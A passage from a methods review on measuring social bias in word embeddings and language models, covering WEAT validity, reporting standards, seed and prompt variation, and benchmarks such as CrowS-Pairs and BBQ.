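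The experiment supports whitening for GPT-2, where cosines barely reflected people's ratings beforehand. It gives much less support for word2vec, whose vectors were already well spread. Whitening slightly lowered their agreement with WordSim-353 and slightly raised it on another word list, yet three of the ten WEAT results were no longer significant afterward. Because the original vectors had so little wrong with them, it is hard to treat this loss of significance as a correction.

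Ono and colleagues' way of judging the WEAT results is also questionable. They treat the return of the association between weapons and unpleasantness as a sign that whitening works, because psychologists reliably find that association in people. But psychologists have also found the tests' racial associations in people, and these account for eight of the twelve results that disappeared. If agreement with people is the standard, whitening improved some results and made others worse.

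Whitening also adds choices to report. The whitening matrix depends on which words or sentences are sampled, and Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 from WikiText-103. They also added 0.001 to every variance to avoid greatly magnifying directions with almost no variation. They did not test how much either choice affects the scores. They sensibly recommend publishing whitened scores alongside the raw ones.

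Whitening would make the baseline for direct bias more predictable but would not remove the effect of dimension. After whitening, the cosines of random words had a standard deviation of 0.113 in the 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and 0.067 in the 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, compared with 0.100 and 0.058 for random directions. The whitened vectors therefore behave much more like the random directions in the geometric calculation, and their scores should shrink in the same way as dimension increases.

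### A precise score can measure the wrong thing

A score with a zero, a unit and a narrow confidence interval may still fail to measure bias. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use terms from the social sciences to explain this problem. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and must infer from things they can observe. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs, and valid to the extent that it captures the construct.

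One of their examples is software that American health care providers used to find the patients who most needed extra help. It predicted each patient's future costs and used them as a measure of need. In one system, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, because Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this. Similarly, more seeds and longer word lists make a bias score more reliable but not more valid.

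Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into several kinds, and embedding scores do better on some than on others. Convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct, is moderate if we judge by crowdsourced stereotype ratings. Discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not pick up unrelated things, is weaker, because frequent words score as male even in shuffled text, which contains no real gender associations. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should depend on the construct. For a bias score, the obvious thing to predict is unfair behaviour by software that uses the vectors.

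### Embedding scores and bias in applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction with hundreds of models. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and raised or lowered their bias, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They measured the bias of each version with WEAT and built each version into a working system.

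One kind of system identified whom a pronoun referred to. Its bias was the drop in accuracy when, for example, *she* referred to a farmer rather than a nurse. The other kind detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and its bias was the difference in accuracy between targeted groups, such as men and women.

No relationship between WEAT and bias in the application held across tasks, languages and types of vector. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the pronoun task for word2vec, but not for fastText. For hate speech, there was usually no correlation and sometimes a negative one. Even before any adjustment, the type of vector could reverse the application's bias. Precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

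Part of the problem was that WEAT compared words for careers, mathematics or science with words for family or the arts, while the pronoun test used particular occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took the WEAT words from each application's own test data and repeated the analysis with 45 sets of vectors. The table gives the word2vec rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gap in F1, which combines precision with the share of cases the system finds.

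| Application test | WEAT with words from the test | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, first set of sentences | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Pronouns, set with grammatical clues | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech, men and women | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, white and African American English | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias in the pronoun task very well, and fastText gave similar results. The correlations for hate speech stayed low. Katô and Miyao suggest that a pronoun system depends directly on which words lie close together, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

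The high correlations come from vectors that the researchers had deliberately pushed varying distances, over a wide range, towards or away from the same stereotypes. Ordinary vectors differ much less, so WEAT may be worse at ranking them. The results also show that a WEAT score of 0 is unreliable in practice, since the pronoun system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 at that score. The system may have learned stereotypes from its own training data, which no measurement of the vectors would reveal.

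Research on language models has found the same sensitivity to the test material. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal bias measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation when it was computed on a different data set. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes from a literature review that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

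An engineer should therefore test the finished system, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise, rather than choose vectors by their bias score. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe human texts. A historian studying how newspapers wrote about women has no application to test, so the weak link between bias scores and bias in applications matters little. Employment records and stereotype ratings from the period, and a count of how often the newspapers mentioned women, are more relevant checks.

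## What a complete report contains, and what papers do in practice

A reader who doesn't know the text, training settings, word lists or formula behind a bias score can mistake the effect of one of them for bias or its absence. The table lists what a report needs to contain and the mistake each item prevents. In the last column, "2019" marks items that Mirzaev and colleagues requested, and "evidence" marks other items that experiments or simple calculations support.

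| Item | Mistake it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus, with dates, size and preprocessing | Taking a difference in text cleaning for a difference in bias | Evidence |
| Algorithm, software and version | Assuming the wrong defaults, such as five passes instead of one | 2019 (algorithm), evidence (version) |
| Number of dimensions | Taking shrinking cosines for falling bias | 2019 |
| Window, passes, negative samples, smoothing | Comparing two training set-ups as if only the corpus differed | 2019 |
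| Minimum count | Overlooking words that got no vector | 2019 |
| Word vectors alone, or summed with context vectors | Applying a score or interval to the wrong file | Evidence |
| Seeds and number of training runs | Treating the result of one run as a property of the corpus | Evidence |
| Full word lists, their sources and any dropped words | Finding an association that the list itself contains | Antoniak and Mimno |
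| Word frequencies | Taking a common word for a male one | Evidence |
| Exact formula | Reading 1.92 and 1.66 as different results when the cosines are identical | Evidence |
| Interval, its level, and what varied | Ranking two scores that another word list could reverse | 2019 (choice of words), evidence (the rest) |
| Score of each word | Judging a difference from two separate intervals | Evidence |
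| Baseline | Taking chance leanings for bias | Evidence |

Mirzaev and colleagues do not list the settings a complete report must include, so the rows for the window, the passes and the minimum count add that detail.

Dropped words can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with five neutral words, corpus A scored higher than corpus B on every word, with an average of 0.080 against 0.066. Suppose that A contains the fifth word too rarely to give it a vector. The average of A's remaining four words is 0.065, just below B's 0.066. A reader can spot this only if the report names the missing word.

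An interval also needs a label, because the number after a "±" sign could be the standard deviation (0.047 for corpus A), the standard error (0.021) or half the width of the 95 per cent interval (0.059).

### A bare score and a full report

All the numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two newspapers links occupations more strongly with gender. A bare report of the result would be:

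> Direct gender bias is 0.081 in newspaper A and 0.074 in newspaper B.

A full report could still be short:

> Direct bias is 0.081 in newspaper A (95% interval 0.070 to 0.094) and 0.074 in newspaper B (0.064 to 0.086), a difference of 0.007 (−0.002 to 0.016). We used all articles from 2015 to 2019, in lower case and split into words with spaCy 3.7, which gave 31 million words for A and 29 million for B. For each newspaper, we trained ten skip-gram models (seeds 1 to 10) in Gensim 4.3 with 200 dimensions, window 5, minimum count 10, 5 passes, 5 negative samples, smoothing exponent 0.75, a threshold of 0.001 for common words, and other settings at their defaults. We used only the word vectors. We took nine of the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, leaving out *gal–guy* because *gal* occurs only six times in B, and a random sample of 200 occupations from the 640 titles that occur at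 least 100 times in each newspaper. *He* is 2.4 times as common as *she* in A and 2.3 times in B. A supplementary file gives every word with its frequency and score. Direct bias is the average absolute cosine of the occupations with the first principal component of the pair differences, where each difference is scaled to length 1 and entered with both signs. Scores are means over the ten models, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.002 in both newspapers. The intervals are percentiles from 10,000 redraws of the pairs and occupations, with the same words for both newspapers in each redraw, and do not cover the choice of articles. For 2,000 other words of similar frequency, the average is 0.058 in A and 0.057 in B. Occupations exceed this baseline by 0.023 in A (0.012 to 0.035) and by 0.017 in B (0.007 to 0.028).

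A reader of the bare report learns only that A's score was higher. Many would conclude that A is the more biased newspaper, but the full report does not support that. The interval for the difference includes zero, so a different choice of words could give B the higher score.

The full report does support the more modest finding that, in both newspapers, occupations lean along the gender direction more than ordinary words do. After averaging over ten models, seed noise contributes a standard error of only about 0.0009 to the difference, so training more models would do little to settle the ranking, though longer word lists might help.

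With the full report, another researcher could add a third newspaper to the comparison by training on it with the same settings and scoring the same words. The bare report lacks the details needed to do this. Neither report supports a claim about newspapers in general, but the full one makes this clear by naming the articles and stating that the intervals do not include uncertainty from the choice of articles.

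### What conference checklists ask for

Conferences already ask authors for many of these items, but their rules cover experiments of all kinds and don't set a standard for embedding bias scores.

On an older checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors state whether they specified all the training details, including the hyper-parameters and how they chose them. They also state whether they reported error bars, for example from repeated runs with different random seeds. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, reports that the 2023 version also accepted other information about statistical significance, and that in 2024 the conference added that authors should make clear which "factors of variability" their error bars capture.

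Recht agrees that it is good to check whether a result is stable, but calls the additions "statistics creep". For bias scores, though, the 2024 addition is worth the extra line, because intervals from seeds, documents and words measure different kinds of variation, and readers can't tell them apart without a label.

Authors submitting to ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, fill in a checklist. It covers the experimental set-up, including preprocessing, the search for hyper-parameters and the best values found. It also covers descriptive statistics for the results, such as error bars, and whether a number is a maximum, a mean or the outcome of a single run. Authors who use existing software should report the implementation and its settings, because "different implementations of the same metric can lead to slightly different results".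 The example is ROUGE, a score for automatic summaries, but the warning applies equally to WEAT.

Under the ACL Rolling Review checklist, authors who analyse bias in models should say which definition of bias they use and why. This explains what the score means, which training settings and intervals cannot do. However, the checklist's suggested ways to compute error bars do not include resampling word lists, so a paper could satisfy it by training with five seeds and reporting the spread, without giving the interval that Mirzaev and colleagues asked for.

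### Model cards and STREAM

Model cards are documents in which developers describe a model, its performance and its risks. ACL Rolling Review lists them among its suggested documentation tools. Developers of word vectors could use a card to record the corpus, the software and every training setting, and distribute it with the vectors. A bias score still needs its own report, because the person who computes it chooses the words and the formula later.

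*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard from a distant field. It sets out how AI developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts. Its criteria cover the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and most have two levels, a minimum and full credit.

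To meet the standard's minimum for uncertainty, a report must give a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval, and must state the level of any confidence interval. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs and present the figures where readers can find them, in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. For alternative test conditions, developers must at least give results for major variations or state that they did not test any. They must also give a baseline, usually the performance of human experts, or explain why they have none and offer another point of comparison.

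The criterion for uncertainty leaves out what the interval covers, which a paper should state so that readers don't have to work it out. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues report a mean score of 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 42.1 to 52.5, and elsewhere give the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Since 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is about 5.1, close to half the width of the interval, the interval probably reflects variation between runs but not the choice of test questions.

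Two levels of reporting would also suit bias scores, although McCaslin and colleagues do not suggest this. The minimum could be everything that needs no retraining: the settings, the word lists, the formula, a baseline and a confidence interval for the choice of words. Full credit could also require retraining with several seeds and, for claims about a wider culture, on resampled documents.

### What three papers disclose

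The 2019 paper is short and does not itself give a complete account. Two more recent papers make a useful comparison. One is Sakai and colleagues' study of Japanese books and magazines. The other, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), mainly tests how language models respond to job advertisements but also reports WEAT scores.

| Item | Mirzaev and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues | Kitahara and Yamaguchi |
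|---|---|---|---|
| Model | skip-gram and GloVe | skip-gram, with the code named | two existing embedding models, no version or size |
| Dimensions | yes | 300 | no |
| Window | no | 4 | no |
| Negative samples | no | 10 | no |
| Passes and seed | no | not in the main text | no |
| Words | examples only | one list in full, the others by row number in a dictionary | all job advertisements in full, attribute lists by reference |
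| Uncertainty | charts of resampled scores, some p-values | 95% intervals from 1,000 redraws of the words | p-values from 2,000 permutations, no intervals |

Sakai and colleagues come closest to reporting the full list. They name the program that split the Japanese text into words and the historical dictionary it used. They used a window of 4 and explain that a wider one was impossible because the National Diet Library released the text only as sequences of up to five words. Copyright prevented them from printing the home and work lists, but anyone with a licence for the dictionary can look up the row numbers.

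They also report how many words they dropped. To compare the same words in every year, they kept only those with a vector in all 100 yearly models. This, along with removing a few openly gendered words, cut the home list from 148 words to 85 and the work list from 837 to 551. The remaining words stayed in use all century, and a list with more short-lived words might show a different trend.

The missing seeds matter less here than they would for a single score. Sakai and colleagues trained one model per year, so training noise affects every yearly value. When they fit a line through 45 or more years, that noise adds to the scatter around the line, which the trend test takes into account. This works if the noise is independent from year to year, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare two individual years, such as 1910 and 1911.

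Sakai and colleagues also concede that their intervals do not cover other reasonable definitions of home, work or politics.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared 20 "agentic" job advertisements, containing words such as *competitive*, with 20 "communal" ones, containing words such as *supportive*. They tested the titles and the full descriptions in two embedding models, using the male and female word lists of Caliskan and colleagues. In all four tests, the agentic advertisements were closer to male words, as expected, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

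The smallest p-values are 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is normally the lowest value a test with 2,000 random regroupings can give. They are best read as "no more than about 0.0005". For an effect size of 1.45 with 40 target texts, the t-test formula gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁷, so the grouping of these advertisements is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The p-values do not show how precise the effect sizes are. If we treat the 20 advertisements on each side as random samples and assume that their associations are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.4 for the score of 1.01, and from about 1.1 to 1.6 for the score of 1.45. The direction of the effect is clear, but the lowest score could represent anything from a modest separation to a strong one. These intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of male and female words.

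The population that the advertisements represent is also unclear. A language model drafted them from instructions to include agentic or communal vocabulary, and one of the researchers then edited them. The job titles in the two groups differ in occupation as well as tone, for example *Senior Sales Strategist* versus *Patient Care Coordinator*. Readers can see all this because Kitahara and Yamaguchi printed every advertisement, while most bias papers disclose less about their word lists.

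Their description of the embedding models is much weaker, giving only the names "Gemma-embedding" and "Qwen3-embedding", without a version, size or number of dimensions. They give the developer and number of parameters for the six chat models in the main experiments, so they seem to have taken less care with the WEAT test because of its supporting role. They do warn that the test offers only indirect evidence about the chat models.

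### Software that makes bare scores easy

Software may make authors more likely to leave out confidence intervals. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that collects many fairness metrics. Its WEAT function returns an effect size and, optionally, a permutation p-value. The documented options do not include a confidence interval, and the worked example turns the p-value off, so an author who follows it gets only the effect size.

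The same example shows why a report needs the exact formula. Caliskan and colleagues treated the mathematics and arts words as targets and the male and female words as attributes, so they divided by the standard deviation across the mathematics and arts words. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues reverse these roles, so they divide by the standard deviation across the male and female words. The numerator is the same either way, but the effect size generally is not. Two researchers could therefore use identical vectors and word lists, both write "WEAT", and publish different scores.

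### Counting how many papers comply

Three papers are too few to show what is usual. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examines checklist answers from across natural language processing. The checklist items include the hyper-parameters of the best model, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and summary statistics such as the variance or error bars. These items overlap with the list above, but the study covers the whole field, so we cannot use its results to estimate how often papers on bias scores report these details.

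It should now be easier to count how many bias papers report details such as error bars. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at that conference and later ones in the same family include their completed checklists as appendices. Anyone could collect the papers that report WEAT or direct bias and read their checklists, but they would still have to read the papers, because a "yes" to the question about error bars may refer to a different experiment from the bias score.

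### The cost of retraining

Most of a complete report takes little extra computing because it requires no new models. Authors can record the settings, publish the word lists, score a few thousand baseline words and resample the words to compute a confidence interval, all with the embeddings they already have.

Repeated training takes computing time, but it is manageable for corpora of moderate size. Van der Togt and colleagues trained models on 20 resampled versions of each of four corpora, using a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory and no graphics processor. Their vectors had 100 dimensions, and the corpora included the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. Training takes longer with larger vectors and corpora, and few researchers could retrain a model on hundreds of billions of words.

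A study with many models can save effort by retraining only some of them. Training five models for each of the 100 years of Japanese text would take 400 extra runs. Training five for each of five well-spaced years would take only 20, and would show roughly how much of a yearly score is noise. The estimate might be poor for years with little text, such as 1945, so the five should include at least one such year.

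If even this is not feasible, authors can say so. ACL Rolling Review accepts a justified "no" as an answer and does not treat it as grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2026) does not count the checklist or technical appendices toward the page limit, so space is not an obstacle either.

### Downloaded vectors with missing records

Sometimes nobody can supply all the details, as with the widely used 2014 GloVe vectors.

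An author who uses such a file can still identify it exactly by its name, source, download date and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). For each setting on the list, the report should give the value or state that it is unknown, because readers can't tell from a blank whether the author looked for it.

The claim has to reflect how well the embedding file is documented. A score from an undocumented file can describe that file, but it is weak evidence about the text the file was trained on. Scoring a second, well-documented file, such as the 2024 GloVe vectors, with the same words would show whether the finding depends on the undocumented one.

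Authors who train their own vectors can spare others this problem by releasing them. Sakai and colleagues published their yearly models, so a reader who doubts the politics list can try another list without retraining the models.

### Multiverse analysis

Even a perfect report describes only one combination of settings. Readers learn that the author used 200 dimensions and a window of 5, but not what the result would have been with 300 and 10. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to transparency rules in the social sciences generally. They support disclosure and preregistration (publishing the plan before the analysis), but both usually cover a single combination of decisions.

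Their remedy is multiverse analysis, which has four steps:

1. List the decisions that the researcher could have made differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each one.
3. Keep the combinations that make sense and remove the rest.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that is left.

Linde and colleagues applied it to three published studies, none of them about word embeddings. One of the studies had found that news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. The team varied six decisions, including the search words for China and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. The finding holds up well, since every estimate was positive, about two thirds were larger than the original, and most of the intervals excluded zero.

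A study of friendships in primary schools found that helpful children have more friends, and that similarly helpful children tend to be friends with each other. Across 324 combinations of settings, the interval for the first result excluded zero in all but five cases, but the interval for the second did so in only 47. The study had reported an interval that excluded zero for the second result too, and fully disclosing its settings would not have shown how unusual that was.

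But part of the apparent fragility in the 47 out of 324 result comes from lost precision. The original analysis could use only 12 of the 34 classrooms because the statistical model did not fit the others acceptably, and some of the new combinations could use as few as three. With so little data, an interval will often include zero even if the effect is real. Linde and colleagues show the results separately by number of classrooms, so readers can see this.

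They also argue for reporting failures. In the China study, some combinations never finished running, and published papers seldom mention such cases. Embedding studies can fail in similar ways, such as when a minimum count removes half a word list or a corpus is too small for GloVe-V at 300 dimensions.

A multiverse analysis comparing two corpora could combine two algorithms, three vector sizes and two window sizes, which gives 12 training configurations. With five seeds each, that means 60 models per corpus. Adding two sets of defining pairs and two lists of occupations would give 48 combinations of settings without further training, because word lists affect only the scoring.

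To summarise the results, it is better to subtract one corpus's score from the other's within each combination and report the sign and interval of the difference than to pool the raw scores. Direct bias shrinks with dimension, so pooling scores from 100 and 300 dimensions would produce a wide spread that has little to do with either corpus. If corpus A scores higher in 45 of the 48 combinations, and the three exceptions all use GloVe with 100 dimensions, readers can see how widely the ranking holds and where it fails. They should not read 45 out of 48 as a 94 per cent probability, because the combinations share the same text and many share the same vectors.

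Linde and colleagues acknowledge that running every combination multiplies the work, and recommend a "mini-multiverse" limited to the most important decisions. For embedding scores, the strongest candidates are the number of dimensions and the word lists. Choosing which decisions to include gives authors a new way to favour the answer they want, so Linde and colleagues advise preregistering the choice.

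## How the same demands apply to language models

Large language models contain word vectors too, but researchers usually score their bias from whole sentences. One approach compares sentence probabilities. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks", and the other changes the group, here to young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which

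log P(stereotype) / length > log P(other sentence) / length

where P is the probability that the model gives the sentence. Longer sentences are less probable, so the formula divides by length in bytes. StereoSet, a similar collection, uses the same kind of score.

The other approach counts answers. A question in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, describes a conversation between a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes in high school. The description doesn't settle this, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score looks only at answers that name one of the two people:

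score = 2 × (share of these answers that fit the stereotype) − 1

It is 1 if all of them fit the stereotype, −1 if none do, and 0 if half do.

Both approaches use test items instead of word lists, and a question also needs a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Some tests keep the word lists and put them inside a prompt, as *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) does with GPT-4. Training settings are harder to report than for word vectors, because few researchers can train a large model and many developers disclose little about how they trained theirs.

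### What changes with the seed and the training data

A few developers release every stage of training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used such releases to score more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The models included ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, that differ only in the random seed, and 25 models with about a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of web text and other sources, filtered in different ways.

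The overall scores varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for some types of bias varied much more. The table gives results for CrowS-Pairs, with means and ranges calculated over the ten seeds.

| Bias type | Pairs | Mean score | Range | SD across seeds | SD across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 57.1% | 45.8 to 65.3% | 5.91 | 3.93 |
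| Disability | 65 | 72.3% | 64.6 to 76.9% | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| Race | 508 | 48.8% | 45.3 to 52.0% | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Religion | 111 | 38.0% | 35.1 to 40.5% | 1.74 | 2.93 |
| Gender | 320 | 58.5% | 56.9 to 61.3% | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| All types | 1,677 | 51.3% | 48.8 to 52.8% | 1.21 | 1.77 |

The score for physical appearance varies by 19.44 points across seeds, a difference of 14 sentence pairs (33 out of 72 with one seed and 47 with another). If the result for each pair were an independent coin toss with every seed, the standard deviation would be about 5.9 points for 72 pairs and 4.7 for 111. The standard deviation for physical appearance is at that level, but the one for religion is far below it, so the number of pairs can't fully explain the variation.

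A report should give the score for each type of bias, with the number of test items and, where possible, the spread across seeds. A total of 51.3 per cent, which looks almost neutral, averages scores as different as 72.3 per cent for disability and 38.0 for religion. Publishing only the total also hides the variation between training runs, which makes a single run seem enough. For physical appearance, the difference between two runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points (5.91 × √2). If a developer changes the data, retrains once and sees a drop of ten points, that is weak evidence that the new data helped.

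The comparison of data recipes has this weakness because Yahia and colleagues scored only one seed per recipe. If seed noise is about as large in these models as in Pythia, differences between recipes account for a standard deviation of roughly √(1.77² − 1.21²), or 1.3 points, in the overall score. For physical appearance, the scores vary less across recipes than across seeds, so there is no sign that the recipe affects them.

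Yahia and colleagues also report that keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Seed noise alone gives such differences a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain the fall but not so easily the rise.

### Prompts as a sample

A language model's bias score may depend on how the analyst words the prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites research in which formatting changes alone shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and asks whether bias metrics reflect the model or the prompt.

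In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much bias depends on the prompt. They put 200 stereotyped statements into 401 prompt templates and collected 641,600 responses from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The templates varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the person or institution said to hold the belief, the tone and the wording.

One experiment varied only the wording of the question, using five versions that included "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once for 17.1 per cent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

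That figure overstates the effect of wording, because a model can also change its answer when given the same prompt again. This happened even with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, set to zero. Asking five times also gives an answer more chances to change than asking three times. Gan and colleagues therefore compared three wordings with three identical calls across 320 combinations. Answers changed in 10.5 per cent of cases with different wordings and 6.3 per cent with identical ones.

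The confidence interval for this 4.25-point difference depends on what the analyst resamples. The 95 per cent interval is 0.97 to 7.47 points when the 320 combinations are treated as independent. When Gan and colleagues resampled both the models and the statements, the interval widened to between −2.38 and 11.06, which includes zero, so the difference could be chance. The narrower interval may be adequate for a claim about these eight models, but eight is a small sample, as ten defining pairs are, and the experiment doesn't establish that rewording has an effect in language models generally.

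The wordings changed each model's score by 5 to 14 points but left the ranking mostly intact. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues rewrote the 200 statements in the style of four existing tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. GPT-5.4 scored 6.75 points lower than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ style (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 10.5) but 24 points higher in the CrowS-Pairs style (16 to 32).

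Some of these reversals may occur because the tasks measure different things. In the CrowS-Pairs style, the model has to choose the more natural and plausible sentence, and it could do so without endorsing what the sentence says. Gan and colleagues also required an explanation with every answer, and used three of the eight models to judge whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype. The answer and the explanation conflicted in 34.2 per cent of responses, nearly always because the model chose the stereotyped option but did not endorse it in the explanation. A report therefore has to state which part of the response was scored.

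### Why more test items don't fix a bad prompt

For a fixed number of responses, using many prompt templates is better than putting every statement into the same one. Gan and colleagues repeatedly sampled 200 responses per model and compared the resulting scores with the average over 360 templates.

| How the 200 responses were chosen | Average error (points) | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
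| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 kinds of prompt | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Random sampling did almost as well as the carefully balanced design, so the gain comes from using many templates. The errors are measured from the average over this set of prompts, which Gan and colleagues chose for breadth and weighted equally. Real users may ask very different questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise cautions that an interval from resampled test items supports a wider claim only if the items represent a wider population.

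A simplified formula explains why one template does so badly. If each response uses a randomly chosen statement, then

variance of the score ≈ (variance between prompts / number of prompts) + (variance between items / number of items)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts and 40 points across individual items. With one prompt and 200 items, the overall score has a standard deviation of √(25 + 8), or 5.7 points. Using 2,000 items reduces it only to 5.1. Spreading the original 200 items over 20 prompts reduces it to 3.0.

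An ordinary confidence interval includes only the second term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports simulations in which these intervals become less trustworthy as the number of items grows, because the intervals shrink while the error from the prompt stays the same. The remedy is to redraw prompts as well as test items in the term bootstrap, which requires no new responses if the analyst has already used many prompts.

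### One person at a time, or a forced choice

Prompts can present people separately or make the model choose between them. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing tests into both forms. For example, the isolated version might use one prompt to ask whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher and another to ask the same about James. The comparative version names both and requires a choice. Neither version indicates who is better qualified.

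Their measure, the parity gap, is the rate at which the model favours one side minus the rate at which it favours the other, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows its size for gender in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Question | StereoSet | RedditBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Comparative, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
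| Comparative, without reasoning | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The direction of the bias differs between tests. The model favours women in DiscrimEvalGen, where people can receive some advantage, but attributes toxic statements to men in the DecodingTrust test.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparisons reveal prejudice that isolated questions miss, but the two kinds of question measure preference on different scales. A model that rates Mary very slightly above James may answer yes to both isolated questions every time, for a gap of 0, and choose Mary in every comparison, for a gap of 1. The forced choice reveals the preference but greatly exaggerates its strength. The comparative result is more relevant to an employer who asks a model to choose between applicants, and the isolated result to one who has it assess each application separately.

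Letting the model decline to answer also changes the score. When Llama 3.1 70B had this neutral option, it declined 91.9 per cent of the comparative questions in DiscrimEvalGen, and the gap among its remaining answers fell from 0.77 to 0.33. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' results for ten models and five tests, the option moved 23 of the 50 gaps by at least five percentage points, although they describe its effect as marginal and write that it rarely exceeds that amount. A report should give the share of declined questions next to the score, because a gap based on answers to 8 per cent of the questions does not mean the same thing as one based on answers to all of them.

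### What 50 per cent and zero mean

Direct bias has no natural zero, and a score from sentence pairs may not have one either. At 50 per cent, the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely in half of the pairs, and Yahia and colleagues treat any higher score as a sign of stereotyping. But their results for Pythia 1B, a larger relative of the model in the seed experiment, include CrowS-Pairs scores from before training, when the model could not have learned any stereotypes.

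| Bias type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| Religion | 27.0% | 39.6% |
| Sexual orientation | 21.5% | 46.2% |
| All types | 43.6% | 55.9% |

The likely reason is that the formula divides by length. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so the formula favours whichever sentence has more bytes per token. The scores before training would then mostly reflect how group names are spelled.

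Training barely changed the gender score, even though its final value of 58.4 per cent looks like a stereotype. The score for sexual orientation rose by nearly 25 points during training but still looks slightly anti-stereotyped. Subtracting the untrained scores from the trained ones would not give the true bias, because a trained model no longer treats all tokens alike. However, the untrained scores show that 50 per cent is a poor dividing line for some types of bias.

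A BBQ score of 0 is ambiguous too. Yahia and colleagues found that smaller models often favour a particular answer letter. BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the three letters, so a model that always answers A scores about 0 whatever stereotypes it has learned.

### Rankings by three methods

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, prefer rankings, as the 2019 paper does. They argue that knowing a model scored 0.85 is less useful than knowing it is in the top tenth of a representative group. They also tested whether three common methods rank five models the same way, using the same nationalities for each method.

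The first method was to measure accuracy on BBQ. The second was to ask the models loaded questions, such as why men are so bad with children, and have Llama 3.1 70B rate the answers for bias. The third was to score how positive the models' responses were, using another program, and measure how much the scores changed with the group in the prompt.

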